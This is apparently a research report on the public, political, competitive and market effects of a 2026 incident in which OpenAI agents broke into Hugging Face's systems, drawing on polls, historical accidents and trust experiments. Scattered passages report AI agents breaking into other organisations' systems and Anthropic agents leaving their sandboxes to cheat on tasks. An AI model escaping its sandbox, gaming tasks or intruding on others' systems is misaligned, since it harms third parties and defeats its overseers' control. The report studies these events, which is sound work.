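By early December 2026 the incident had led to investigations, a lawsuit and voluntary measures, but no known statute or binding rule. The official reactions that Nguyen and colleagues listed in November were all inquiries. IAPS noted in August that no federal law required AI companies to report on internal models or incidents. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) complained that companies could run such tests without any enforceable standards for containment or outside oversight. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument that Congress should act.

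Some government actions came too early for the incident to have caused them. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes both actions.

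Hugging Face did not announce the break-in until 16 July, so neither action can have been a response to it. The framework might not have prevented the break-in in any case, because it concerns models that a company is about to release, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research.

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission, but the EU had set that date in a law adopted in 2024. The incident therefore did not create these powers, though it may have given the Commission a reason to use them. It also did not prompt most of the claims in the lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October, which mainly concern harm to ChatGPT users.

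### Effects on rivals and on OpenAI

Suspicion spread to OpenAI's competitors partly because they had similar problems. About a week after OpenAI's admission, The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents leaving their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. In one case IAPS describes, a simulated user told Claude to break out, and Claude did not go on to attack another company.

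Such spillover is reasonable if the companies' models and tests share the same weaknesses. OpenAI's defence protects its reputation by describing the problem as common to the industry, which encourages people to think the weaknesses are shared. By December the European Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and both companies had disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' systems.

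Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI that outside researchers or other companies disclosed after the Hugging Face break-in. Such incidents may not have become more common, because publicity also increases reporting, as it did for Toyota.

The clearest harm to OpenAI was delay. It paused some training of its newest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and was still holding back its largest planned training run on 26 August. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as significant but gave no figures. It also said it was strengthening safeguards partly because its forthcoming Astra model was so capable, so the incident cannot account for all of the cost.

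The agents had not affected OpenAI's customer data or the availability of its products, so customers had less immediate reason to leave than Toyota drivers or Tylenol users did. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among the models it had tested, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The pause evidently did not stop OpenAI from competing, although nobody outside the company can tell how much the pause delayed its new models.

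## What opinion surveys show before and after an incident

The share of Americans who saw AI as a top political priority rose sharply after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Support for regulating AI rose less, and no published poll can show that the break-in caused either change. Pollsters know more about the effects of older accidents. Fear of self-driving cars rose after Uber's crash in Tempe but not after Cruise's in San Francisco. American support for nuclear power fell after Three Mile Island and took decades to recover.

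### What a pollster would need

To measure an incident's effect, a pollster should ask the same question shortly before and after it, ideally of the same people and with no other relevant news in between. In practice, the "before" figure usually comes from a poll that someone happened to take months earlier. According to Our World in Data, comparable long-run figures on AI are rare, and most surveys cover only one point in time.

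Chance can also produce an apparent change. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points when opinion is evenly split. The margin for the change between two such polls is 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points, because both polls can be off. Questioning the same 1,000 people twice reduces the error, since most of them give similar answers both times. If the correlation between their first and second answers is 0.7, the margin falls to 4.4 × √(1 − 0.7), or 2.4 points. But people who have answered questions about AI may start to follow the news about it, which would make them less typical of the public.

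An incident can directly change the minds only of people who hear about it. If 30 percent of adults hear of a break-in and support for a new rule rises by 10 points among them, national support rises by 3 points. That change would be just large enough to detect by questioning the same people twice, but two polls of different people could easily miss it. There seems to be no published figure for how many Americans had heard of the Hugging Face break-in. A poll that shows no change could therefore mean either that the news didn't change people's minds or that they never heard it.

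The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked more broadly how much people had heard, read or seen about AI. It surveyed 1,320 people in June and July, after an earlier round in February and March. If enough of the summer interviews took place after OpenAI's admission on 21 July, researchers could compare them with those from before that date. Little other news could have affected the answers in so short a time.

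### Polls from both sides of July 2026

The most useful series is in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Navigator asks people which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October, the largest increase of any issue Navigator tested. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI went from 60 to 66 percent.

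Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had barely changed since March.

Many of the most striking poll results from that autumn have no published figure from before the incident to compare with, so the public may have been just as wary in June. Quinnipiac also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 percent would require those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, according to Labow's *Most adults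 think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

Question format also affects survey results. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33 percent chose a new federal agency, while 48 percent chose independent experts. Someone arguing that the public wants a new agency could cite Harris, and an opponent could cite Navigator.

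Comparing different pollsters is also misleading when their questions look alike. Several asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too fast:

| Poll | Date | Share answering "too fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 2026 | 59% |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | May 2026 | 71% |
| Poll for a group founded by Alex Bores | September 2026 | About half |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% |

The Fox figure comes from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the May figure from YouGov (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported the poll for Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Comparing Fox with AP-NORC would show concern rising five points since the start of the year, while comparing it with YouGov's May figure would show a fall of seven points. The pollsters reached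 people in different ways, and some surveyed all adults while others surveyed only voters, so neither comparison is evidence about July.

### Opinion was already changing

Two of the best American survey series on AI have recent results that predate the incident, or almost certainly do. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, about three weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That figure had stayed between 50 and 52 percent since 2023. It rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became widely known, without any single famous accident.

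The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited about AI held steady, but among adults under 30 it rose from 47 to 55 percent in the year to June 2026. The share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had also risen, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 to 39 percent in a year, and that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had slipped from 31 to 27 percent. These results probably show little or no reaction to the incident. Semafor covered them on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's admission, and a national survey usually takes weeks to conduct and analyse, so Gallup had probably finished most or all of its interviews before the news broke.

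Trust was already low on other measures. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58 percent of Americans trusted AI little or not at all. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) put the share who did not trust AI at all at 36 percent, up nine points since August 2025. A researcher who simply compared 2025 with late 2026 would attribute changes to the break-in that had begun before it. To isolate its effect, the researcher would have to project the existing trend and look for a departure from it. Pew's question will be a good test when Pew next asks it, because the national figure had been flat for three years.

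### Whether attention moved more than attitudes

Navigator's figures suggest that the incident affected how much attention people paid to AI more than it affected their opinions about it. The share of people who made AI a priority tripled, while support for regulation grew by a tenth. Quinnipiac's steady result on harm also supports this interpretation. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict this pattern after a dramatic event, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

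On the two Navigator questions, 93 percent of people in December did not put AI among their five priorities, and 40 percent did not already want more regulation. The share naming AI a priority then rose by a net 14 points, and support for more regulation rose by a net 6. Each gain equals 15 percent of the people who did not already hold that view, so attention and policy support moved equally by this measure.

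The priority question also makes people choose between issues, so AI can rise because they care more about it or because they care less about something else. AI's 21 percent is still modest compared with 61 percent for inflation and 44 percent for jobs and the economy. In the September poll for Bores's group, AI came last among 13 issues that voters cared about.

YouGov found faster change in attitudes than Quinnipiac did. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats polled from 18 to 21 September called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. An earlier YouGov comparison suggests that national averages can hide changes within political groups. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent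 in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If the two groups were equally large, their combined share would have risen by only nine points. Because this comparison spans three years, it provides little evidence about July, but it weakens the claim that attitudes did not change.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to favour slowing or banning it. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. An incident that frightens people could therefore raise support for regulation, though there is less room for it to rise if most people already favour regulation, and distrust of the government could hold it back. In the Fox poll of January 2026,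 only 36 percent of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. But the 2023 survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether frightening a particular person would change that person's views on policy.

### What else happened in those months

The timing of the rise Navigator measured fits the break-in poorly. Only four of the 14 points had appeared by August, after the first weeks of heavy coverage, and those four could have come at any time since December. The other ten came between August and early October. OpenAI's long report on 26 August and the Senate inquiry in September may have revived interest in the break-in, but there was other AI news in September.

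*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes several of these developments. Leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump was resisting a slowdown. Data centres had become an issue in major midterm races. Interviewees also talked about jobs, and one, a truck driver in Minnesota, expected self-driving trucks to replace him.

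Warnings from the industry may have mattered most that month. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its results to a series of warnings in the same week. The break-in may have prompted some of these warnings or made them more believable. If so, a researcher who controlled for the warnings would also remove part of the incident's effect.

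The content of people's worries gives only slight evidence of the break-in's influence. When Navigator asked people for their two greatest concerns about AI, 44 percent chose safety and security, while 35 percent chose the economy and 35 percent chose harm to society. But the safety and security answer covered scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity as well as cyberattacks. Quinnipiac asked more specifically about the source of harm, and 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, as happened in July. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still found that most Americans worried about AI acting by itself to harm people. People can hold both fears, and neither poll has a figure from June for comparison.

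### Fear of self-driving cars after two crashes

AAA, the American motoring association, has asked drivers almost every year since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid | Preceding crash |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber in Tempe, 18 March 2018 |
| January 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
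| January 2023 | 68% | |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise in San Francisco, 2 October 2023 |
| Early 2025 | 61% | |

*By 2021 AAA was letting drivers answer that they were unsure, so the figures up to 2019 are not comparable with the later ones.*

Fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points between December 2017 and April 2018, more than chance would easily explain, and most of the increase remained nine months later. The Tempe crash is the obvious cause, though a Tesla driver in California also died that March while using driver assistance. Fear had also been high in early 2017, so the crash may have undone a year of growing confidence, or the December reading may have been unusually low and part of the rise a return to normal. The single reading between early 2017 and April 2018 is not enough to tell which.

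There was no rise after the Cruise crash. The large increase of that period, 13 points, came between the 2022 and January 2023 surveys, months before the crash. AAA attributed it partly to widely reported crashes in which drivers had relied too much on existing driver-assistance technology. Someone who knew only the year of each event could easily mistakenly attribute the increase to the Cruise crash.

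Slovic's idea of signal value is one possible explanation for the difference. The Tempe crash was the first of its kind, but by 2023 drivers had heard about many failures, so they learned little from one more. Fear was also already high. But AAA ran its April 2018 survey only weeks after Tempe and its January 2024 survey three months after the Cruise crash, so it could have missed a brief reaction to Cruise.

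### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear accidents have produced larger shifts. In July 1977, 69 percent of Americans told CBS News and *New York Times* pollsters that they approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, 46 percent did. Approval was 34 percent after Chernobyl in 1986 and had recovered to 57 percent by 2008.

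The 23-point fall in 1979 is too large to be sampling error, but the two polls were 21 months apart. Opponents of nuclear power had been organising throughout that time, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about the attempted cover-up of a dangerous fault at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. Three Mile Island alone cannot explain the long period of low support either, since Chernobyl came only seven years later and the cost of new reactors was rising.

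The Fukushima accident of March 2011 had a briefer effect on American opinion, at least on one question. Within days of the accident, CBS News found 43 percent approval for new nuclear plants, down from 57 percent in 2008. Gallup's annual March survey, which asks whether people favour nuclear energy as a source of electricity, found 57 percent support just before the earthquake and 57 percent again a year later. The two polls worded their questions differently, so they do not prove that the drop CBS found was temporary, but they do show how much results can depend on timing. An annual survey can miss a reaction that lasts a few months, and a poll taken in the first week can make it look permanent.

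WIN-Gallup International, a polling network unrelated to the American company Gallup, surveyed people in 47 countries in the weeks after the Fukushima accident. Support for nuclear power fell from 57 to 49 percent across all the countries, and from 62 to 39 percent in Japan. The "before" figures came from the same interviews, in which people recalled what they had thought before the earthquake. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so the true change may have been larger.

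Two Swiss researchers, Michael Siegrist and Vivianne Visschers, surveyed the same several hundred people about nuclear power before and after the Fukushima accident. Acceptance fell only moderately, and people's earlier views strongly predicted their later ones. Most adjusted an existing opinion instead of forming a new one.

How long the change in opinion lasted after Fukushima depended on the country. In Britain, support for nuclear power dipped but had largely recovered by the end of 2011. In Japan, where the accident had forced many people from their homes, the *Asahi Shimbun* did not find a majority in favour of restarting reactors until February 2023. Germany changed its policy most quickly. Its government had extended the lives of its reactors in 2010 but reversed that decision within days of the accident, and parliament voted that summer to close them all by 2022. Yet German opinion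 moved less than Japanese opinion, partly because most Germans had already opposed nuclear power before the accident.

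## What experiments show about trust after a failure

Experiments can separate an incident's effect from that of other news, which polls cannot do, by randomly choosing who learns of a failure. In these experiments, people usually lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person, and one AI's failure also lowers their trust in other AI systems. Participants blame a self-driving car somewhat more than a human driver for the same accident. Most experiments on how a firm can win back trust do not concern AI, and hardly anyone has tested whether reading about an AI incident makes people want stricter rules.

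### Losing confidence in an algorithm

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of this in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. In every study, a statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately than the participants.

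In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's results, the human's, both or neither. Participants then chose whose predictions would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human, although in one study that last difference could have been due to chance. Rejecting the model cost them money. In the first study, they would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model, compared with $1.38 with their own predictions.

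Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5.

| Prediction task | Participants | Human forecaster | Fall in confidence in the model after seeing its results | Fall in confidence in the human after seeing their results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 361 | The participant | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Airline passengers | 410 | The participant | 0.17 | None |
| Airline passengers, repeated | 1,036 | The participant | 0.33 | 0.04 |
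| Students | 354 | Someone else | 0.43 | 0.18 |

*Falls are differences between the simple averages of the groups that had and had not seen the results.*

Confidence in the model fell by between 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). But in three of the four studies the human forecaster was the participant, and people may simply forgive their own mistakes. The last study is the fairest comparison because the human forecaster was someone else. Confidence in that person fell less than half as far as confidence in the model, and the difference between the two falls is about the smallest that a sample of that size could distinguish from chance.

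Part of the loss of confidence was a reasonable correction. In the largest study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. In fact, the model got 6 right and people got 2. People who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15, and people who had seen only their own results expected to get 8. Both expectations roughly halved, so confidence in the model fell further only because it had started higher. But this correction cannot explain all of the loss, because among people who still thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55 percent of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

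These studies also cannot show how a single error affects trust, because participants saw 10 or 15 predictions, most of them somewhat wrong and none harmful.

Later experiments found a less consistent pattern. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, though the preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. This is compatible with the earlier result because, as Logg and colleagues point out, the influential studies of aversion concern people who have seen the algorithm err. A result from Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle is harder to reconcile with it. Their participants chose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm, and cared mainly about returns. After seeing errors, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than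 in the human.

Aversion also depends on how the algorithm works and how people can use it. In one experiment, people were no quicker to abandon an erring algorithm than an erring person if the algorithm could learn. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

### From one AI to the others

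Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether one algorithm's failure makes people distrust another that does the same job elsewhere, even though the two may be otherwise unrelated. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results.

In one study, 205 people read a news story, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. In the other main studies, the difference ranged from 0.32 to 0.65 standard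 deviations.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that different contractors had trained the systems and that the systems had little in common, ratings for the algorithm (4.6) and the person (4.5) did not differ reliably. The difference also disappeared when a human official would make the final decision.

Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so there was no baseline for how people would have rated the second algorithm without one. Part of the difference may therefore reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. The contractor result is evidence against this, because a general distrust of algorithms should have persisted despite the description. But the description was close to an instruction not to generalise. The failures were also unmistakable, and Longoni and colleagues say they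 do not know what would happen with an ambiguous one, so the results do not cover most incidents with a disputed cause.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison group without a failure. Participants read about an AI or human assistant at work that either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, 720 people rated how likely assistants of the same kind were to act immorally, on a seven-point scale. The rating for chatbots in general was 2.7 after normal behavior and 3.9 after misconduct. For human assistants, it was 2.7 and 3.5. Both increases were clear, but the difference between them could have been due to chance.

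In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the 684 participants were asked about all AIs or all humans. One AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but one human's did not affect their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. The difference may also reflect ordinary learning, since people know much less about AIs than about other people. Participants still judged the AI itself less harshly than the human who had done the same thing.

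How people describe an incident may therefore affect how far distrust spreads. In another of Longoni and colleagues' studies, 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits. They rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.1 for another algorithm but 4.2 for another brand. Nobody seems to have tested whether this applies to the Hugging Face break-in, but if it does, OpenAI's account of misaligned models should damage its rivals more than its critics' account of bad management at one company would.

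Distrust can also spread to an institution that uses AI. In one study, 200 people read about an algorithm or a person at one police department making mistakes in preventing child abuse. Trust in a second department was 2.5 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.0 if it relied on a person, a difference of more than one standard deviation. The mistakes probably do not explain the whole difference, because some people may already have disliked the idea of police using an algorithm for this work.

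### Blame for the same accident

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave imaginary cases to 967 judges at training conferences in the United States and Canada. In each case, a taxi hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either a human driver or the sensors of a fully self-driving car. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

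In the first experiment, with 531 judges, the pedestrian had been jaywalking and looking at her phone. On average, judges assigned the taxi 52 percent of the fault when it was self-driving and 43 percent when a human drove it. The difference is about 0.36 standard deviations, but it could decide a case. Under the rules in the states concerned, an injured person who is more than half to blame gets nothing. With damages of $100,000, a judge who assigned the average share of fault would award the pedestrian $52,000 against the self-driving taxi and nothing against the human driver.

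Some judges also read a name for the driver. They assigned the driver 39 percent of the fault when the name was Brad, 43 percent when it was DeShawn and 47 percent when it was Bonnie. Bonnie's share was not reliably different from the self-driving car's, so the effect of automation was hard to distinguish from the effect of giving the driver a woman's name.

The second experiment asked 436 other judges to set damages for pain and suffering, and about a fifth of them did not answer. The average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. A few very large awards raised both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each group. The groups differed most clearly in the share of judges who awarded nothing, which was 13 percent for the human-driven taxi and about 6 percent for the self-driving one.

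Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret both results as bias. This is convincing for damages, because an injury hurts as much whatever caused it. The judges' decisions on fault are easier to defend. A driver who misses something because of glare makes an individual mistake, but if glare interferes with a sensor, every car with the same sensor and software may have the problem, and the company can fix them all. A judge might reasonably want to give the company a stronger reason to do so.

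In experiments, ordinary people mostly agree with the judges when the car is driving alone. In one that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, participants blamed the automated system more than a human driver for the same accident in five of six cases. In another, people in a driving simulator had a crash that another car plainly caused. Those using an automated driving feature still blamed the feature, while those driving themselves blamed the other car.

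The pattern changes when a human and a machine share control. In one experiment, people assigned less blame to the machine when both had made a mistake, and in another they blamed humans more for a deadly accident. In a third, based on a case much like Uber's crash in Tempe, a bare majority thought the distracted operator should bear full legal responsibility. People also sometimes judge machines less harshly on moral questions. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which participants found harm to pedestrians more permissible when an automated vehicle caused it than when a human driver did.

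### Denying, apologising, explaining or disclosing first

Whether a firm should apologise depends on what people think it did wrong. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the tax code, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of cheating on purpose. People tend to think that anyone can make a mistake and learn from it, but that a single dishonest act reveals someone's character.

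The advantage of denial depended on later evidence. Trust recovered better when people later proved guilty had apologised and people later proved innocent had denied the charge. When the cause of a failure is disputed, a firm has to respond before the facts are known. Toyota, for example, later had to admit that its assurances about floor mats were misleading.

Experiments also suggest that an organisation does better to disclose a failure before others do, which researchers call "stealing thunder". In a 2005 study by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants found an organisation more credible, and its crisis less serious, when it announced the crisis itself than when someone else revealed it. But in such experiments, the announcement usually contains all the bad news. OpenAI was the first to disclose its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the details of the warnings its staff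 had missed came out later.

When a machine fails repeatedly, every attempt to repair trust becomes less effective. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and then apologised, denied fault, explained itself or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored its trustworthiness. Denial was consistently the least effective, and the other three worked about equally well. Timing can also matter. In a 2015 experiment on emergency evacuation, Paul Robinette and colleagues found that a robot's apology or promise did little immediately after its mistake, but helped if it came when people were deciding whether to follow the robot again.

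Longoni and colleagues summarise research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm, because they held the algorithm less responsible. Together with the research on spillover, this suggests that a firm may protect its own reputation by blaming its AI, while its competitors have to deal with the distrust this creates.

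None of these experiments compared all four responses after a serious incident involving a current AI model. The apology also came from a robot rather than a company, and a user might accept an apology from one but not the other.

### Whether reading about an incident raises support for rules

Few researchers have tried to measure how an AI failure changes public trust. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, and only about 31 used survey experiments. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites evidence that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions. News of an actual failure may have a larger effect than a description of a risk.

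The closest test with a current AI system is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to rate arguments as they heard them. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risks from AI. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. It reports that the account made catastrophe seem much more plausible and horrified many participants.

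This was not a randomised experiment. The scripts for the two rounds also differed in other ways, and the second acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made people more receptive. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the change.

Participants in the first round already favoured the six policies the firm tested, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so the break-in could hardly have created that support. Even after hearing about the break-in, conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. An incident may therefore change how seriously people take a danger without much changing which rules they support.

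*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. Bullock and colleagues, however, found that trust in AI companies did matter. If the seven-country result also holds after an incident, the incident would increase support for regulation more by making people see AI as risky than by making them distrust the company. But that study compared different people and did not show any of them an incident.

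### Why the effects look larger in experiments than in polls

Manoli and colleagues' experiments suggest that one AI's misconduct should damage the reputation of all AI. But opinion barely changed after the Hugging Face break-in, as measured by Quinnipiac's question about harm, or after the Cruise crash, as measured by the AAA's surveys.

One reason is that everyone in an experiment learns about the failure, and researchers usually exclude people who did not pay attention. Manoli and colleagues excluded 182 of the 866 people they recruited for their second experiment, some of them for failing attention checks. Most of Engagious's participants, by contrast, had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in before their session.

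Participants also answer within minutes, before they have had time to forget. In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, the effect on opinions of chatbots was about 0.9 standard deviations. If 30 percent of the public heard about a similar incident and reacted just as strongly, the national average would move by 0.27 standard deviations. If three-quarters of that reaction faded before the next survey, only 0.07 would remain, and two polls of 1,000 people each cannot reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.09. Polls could therefore show no change even if the laboratory result is accurate.

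Participants who read invented stories also lack much of what people would normally know. They see one account of an unfamiliar system, with no reply from the company and no long experience of using the product. The paid choices in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies are better evidence of behaviour than ratings on a scale, but switching to the human forecaster took no effort, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot at work may have no convenient substitute. People can also misjudge what they will do, as Tylenol's recovery showed.

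Experiments could also underestimate the effect of a major incident. Participants usually read one story alone, while the public may see weeks of coverage and hear friends and politicians repeat it. If Kuran and Sunstein are right about cascades, that repetition could produce a larger reaction than any single story. A judge in a real trial, however, would hear days of evidence and argument, which might reduce or increase the bias that Rachlinski and Wistrich found.

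## What prices, usage and patents show after a crisis

Prices, sales, medical records and patents show what people and firms did when their choices had consequences. Participants in an experiment can say that they distrust a product without having to give it up. Used Toyotas lost very little value after the recalls of 2009 and 2010. After hospitals overdosed patients with CT scanners, doctors ordered fewer scans and manufacturers made the machines safer. But when patients sued the companies that supplied material for medical implants, American firms developed fewer new implants.

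### Used Toyotas and used Audis

In *Sudden Unintended Used‐Price Deceleration?* (2013), the economist Robert Hammond compared the change in resale prices for Toyotas with the change for other major manufacturers' cars. He studied used cars because new-car prices depend partly on promotions, advertising and the launch of new models, according to NC State's *Toyota Recalls Made No Dent On Their Brand*.

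Toyota recalled more than nine million vehicles worldwide. Hammond found that the recalled vehicles lost less than 2 percent of their resale value, too little to distinguish from chance, and that the loss did not last beyond December 2009. Used prices apparently did not fall again when the sticking-pedal recall and the congressional hearings followed.

Prices could still have fallen by 1 or 2 percent. On eight million cars in the United States worth $10,000 each, a 2 percent drop would total $1.6 billion, although only owners who sold during those few weeks would have lost any of it. Toyota's later settlement with owners, worth more than $1 billion, is not evidence that prices fell by that much.

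Hammond's estimate would be too low if the recalls also made buyers wary of the cars he used for comparison. Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis found that car recalls also led to more negative talk online about rival makes, according to the University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms rivals too* (2015). More negative talk does not necessarily mean lower prices, but it makes this kind of error plausible.

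Audi owners lost much more. After recalls over similar complaints in 1986, the average price of Audis fell by more than 16 percent over six months relative to similar cars. Hammond concludes that having a firmly established reputation matters more than having a reputation for high quality. Bayesian updating would predict this, because millions of Americans had driven Toyotas for years and had a lot of evidence to weigh against the news, while few had much experience with Audis.

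This comparison covers only two brands, so other explanations are possible. The Audi 5000 drew about 20 times as many complaints per car as the average make, so buyers also had stronger evidence against it. An analyst quoted in Auto Remarketing's *Toyota Recall Makes Waves Throughout the Industry; How Will It End?* said demand for new and used Audis suffered for more than 15 years, though he admitted resale data from the 1980s were limited. If he is right, the damage lasted long after government engineers blamed the accelerations mainly on drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

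### Why Toyota's sales fell when used prices hardly did

Shin, Richardson and Soluade estimated in *Assessing Sales Loss from Automobile Recalls through Event Study* (2012) that Toyota's sales might decline for five months after a major recall. They used an event study, which predicts from earlier figures what would have happened without the event and counts the shortfall as the event's effect. In *Assessing sales loss from automobile recalls* (2014), they found that recalls of more than 500,000 cars reduced Toyota's market share after three months, while its share price reacted at once.

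These estimates are less reliable than Hammond's. The first paper treated each recall as independent of the others, although Toyota's largest recalls came only a few months apart. The second found that small recalls raised Toyota's market share after four months. A recall seems unlikely to attract customers, so this result may reflect other influences on sales.

The sales estimates and Hammond's can both be right, because sales count the new cars bought in a given month and Hammond's estimates track what buyers pay for used ones. A customer who waits until summer to buy a Camry lowers Toyota's spring sales without lowering the price of used Camrys. Toyota also stopped selling eight models in late January 2010 while it prepared a repair, so sales fell partly because those models were unavailable, as Tylenol capsules were in 1982.

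Competitors also tried to win Toyota's customers. General Motors offered Toyota owners special incentives, although some of the brands it advertised used the same accelerator pedal as Toyota (Fang, Astvansh and colleagues, 2024). A buyer who switched to GM may have wanted the discount rather than a safer car. Both kinds of study still found that the damage to Toyota was temporary.

### Losses at firms that had recalled nothing

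Shin and colleagues also found that Honda's market share followed a similar path to Toyota's, and inferred that consumers saw the two companies as alike. That is weak evidence of spillover, because a recession or a change in fuel prices could also move both companies' sales together.

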